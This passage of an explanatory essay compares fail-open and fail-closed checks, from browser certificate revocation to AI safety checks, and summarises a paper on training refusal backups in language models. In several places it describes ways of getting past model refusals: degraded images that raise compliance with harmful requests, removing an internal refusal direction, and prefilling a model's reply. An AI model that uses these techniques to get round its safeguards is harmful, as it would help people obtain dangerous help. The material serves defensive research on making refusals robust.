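| Design | What happens if the information doesn't arrive | What someone can gain by blocking it |
|---|---|---|
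| Live check, soft-fail | The browser connects anyway | Use of a revoked certificate, by blocking the check during the attack |
| Live check, hard-fail | The browser refuses to connect | An outage at many sites, by overwhelming one authority |
| List sent in advance | The browser uses its last list | Use of a revoked certificate, but only by blocking every update since the revocation |
| Certificate valid for a few days | The certificate expires | An outage at a site, but only by preventing renewal for days |

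Short-lived certificates fail closed, but slowly enough that an authority's six-hour outage does no harm. They also follow Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to base access on permission rather than exclusion. A browser that relies on a revocation list accepts an impostor if the message revoking the certificate is lost. A site with a short-lived certificate must keep renewing it, so a lost message eventually shuts the site out. An AI agent's permission to spend money could work the same way, lapsing every hour unless a monitoring program renewed it. Blocking the monitor would then stop the agent's spending.

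The industry has adopted both changes gradually. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree common rules, made live checks optional in *Ballot SC063v4* (2023). The ballot also required authorities to publish revocation lists and exempted certificates lasting a few days from revocation. In August 2025, Let's Encrypt switched off its live-check service, which had recently been handling about 340 billion requests a month. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, so the weakness of soft-fail was not the deciding factor. Google's certificate authority postponed its own switch-off to May 2026 because some customers needed more time, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025).

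CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) reduces the maximum lifetime of a certificate in stages from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. No member voted against it, though five certificate authorities abstained. Let's Encrypt has offered six-day certificates to everyone since January 2026 but has no plan to make them the default (McPherrin, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, 2026). Its default lifetime is still 90 days and will fall to 64 in February 2027 and 45 in 2028 (Let's Encrypt, *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027*, 2026).

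These lifetimes may still be too long. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, argues that attackers now need only minutes, so 45 days is hardly better than 90. But very short lifetimes leave little time to repair a failed renewal. Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, expects a seven-day limit for the next, quantum-resistant type of certificate. A site that renews on day four would have three days to fix a fault, or about one if the fault occurs at a weekend.

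### Protected or restrained?

Langley made an exception for signed software. Before running a program, a computer can check whether the publisher's certificate has been revoked. A criminal who emails someone a malicious program usually doesn't control that person's internet connection, so the check normally gets through. Soft-fail is useful here because only a much more capable attacker could get past it.

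Designers can settle many cases by asking whether the check protects or restrains the person who can degrade the channel. People it protects normally have no reason to degrade the channel, so designers can still use accident rates to weigh the harm of failing open against the harm of failing closed. People it restrains do have a reason, and if the check fails open, they can turn it off by degrading the channel.

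In the blurred pill bottle example, the user who takes the photo would also be harmed by a wrong answer. The safety check protects that user, so the assistant can treat the blur as an accident and ask for another photo. If the user instead asks how to hide the crushed tablets in someone's drink, the check restrains the user, who may have blurred the photo to get around it, so the assistant shouldn't offer its best guess.

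Someone thinking of taking an overdose may want to get around a check that exists for their own safety, so a developer should plan for deliberately degraded input even when only the user is at risk. Teenagers may likewise want to get around ChatGPT's age check, which is meant to protect them. OpenAI's default handles this well, because a teenager who hides the signs of their age gets the stricter version.

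When someone puts a harmful request in a poor image, the person the safety check is meant to restrain also controls the image quality. Song and colleagues found that models comply more often with harmful requests in poor images, even when the models can still read the text, which gives people with harmful aims a reason to send such images. Failing closed is easier to justify here than it was for browsers, because a degraded image blocks only the sender's own request. Failing closed also blocks honest users with poor cameras, but the assistant can ask them to type or speak the request, which most can do easily. A harmful request loses the advantage of the poor image once it is typed or spoken.

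If an assistant that reads messages from other people stopped handling the whole inbox because of one unreadable attachment, any stranger could shut it down by sending one. It should set aside that attachment and carry on with the rest.

A blocked security camera is a harder case, because almost anyone may be able to reach the camera. Intruders have a reason to cover the lens because the camera restrains them, while the residents it protects have no such reason. If the software treats a dark picture as an empty corridor, it fails open for the intruder. It should treat the loss of the picture as a separate event, as an alarm circuit does when a wire breaks.

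If covering the camera's lens locked every door or called the police, a prankster could use it against the residents. Repeated false alarms might also teach the guards to ignore the camera, which would help an intruder. The first response should therefore be one that does little harm when repeated, such as sending a guard to look while the exits stay usable. A second sensor also helps if the same person can't easily disable both.

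### Training refusals to survive a partial failure

An attacker may also weaken a model's refusals through the wording of a request, without degrading the input. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) argue that refusal in current models fails open under such attacks because it depends too heavily on one internal direction, which is a pattern in the numbers a model computes. They found this direction by averaging those numbers separately over harmful and harmless requests and taking the difference.

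When Coalson and Hong removed one direction involved in refusal from four models, the share of plainly worded harmful requests that got harmful answers rose from at most 2.5% to between 60% and 92%. All six kinds of attack they studied also weakened this direction, by up to 83%. Earlier researchers had found several directions involved in refusal, but Coalson and Hong reply that the others don't work as backups if removing one is enough to get harmful answers.

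The training method forces the model to develop backup ways to refuse. In each of ten rounds, the method finds a direction whose removal stops the model refusing, blocks it along with all those found earlier, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without them. The training also keeps the model's replies to harmless requests, including 200 that sound harmful, close to the original model's.

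The table shows success rates averaged over the six attacks. The last two columns come from a separate set of 50 harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, before | Attacks that succeeded, after | Harmless requests answered, before | Harmless requests answered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama3-8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
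| Gemma2-2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

Attacks succeeded far less often in every model. But Llama2-7B and Gemma2-9B also refused many more harmless requests, so part of their improvement may come from a stricter refusal threshold. Coalson and Hong report that their models answered 88.5% of harmless requests on average, but half of that figure comes from ordinary requests, which models seldom refuse. With the best competing method, 2.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.6% for theirs, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Models using the competing method answered only 77.6% of harmless requests.

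There is good evidence that the backups work in Llama3-8B. Removing all ten directions found in training raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. Removing all ten raised it to 97% in a version trained with only the latest direction blocked each time. But the trained Llama3-8B still gave harmful answers more than 80% of the time when attackers could also control the start of its reply.

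Coalson and Hong tested only text, so their results don't show what happens with degraded images or sound. The five models date from 2023 and 2024, and none was trained to reason before answering.

They also use "fail-closed" in an unusual sense. Their models keep refusing after losing part of the refusal mechanism, which engineers would call fail-operational, but the models don't learn to withhold an answer when evidence is missing. Backup refusal directions might help if an image weakens one direction, as a blank image may do in some models. They wouldn't help if blur hid the only sign of harm, because every direction depends on that sign.
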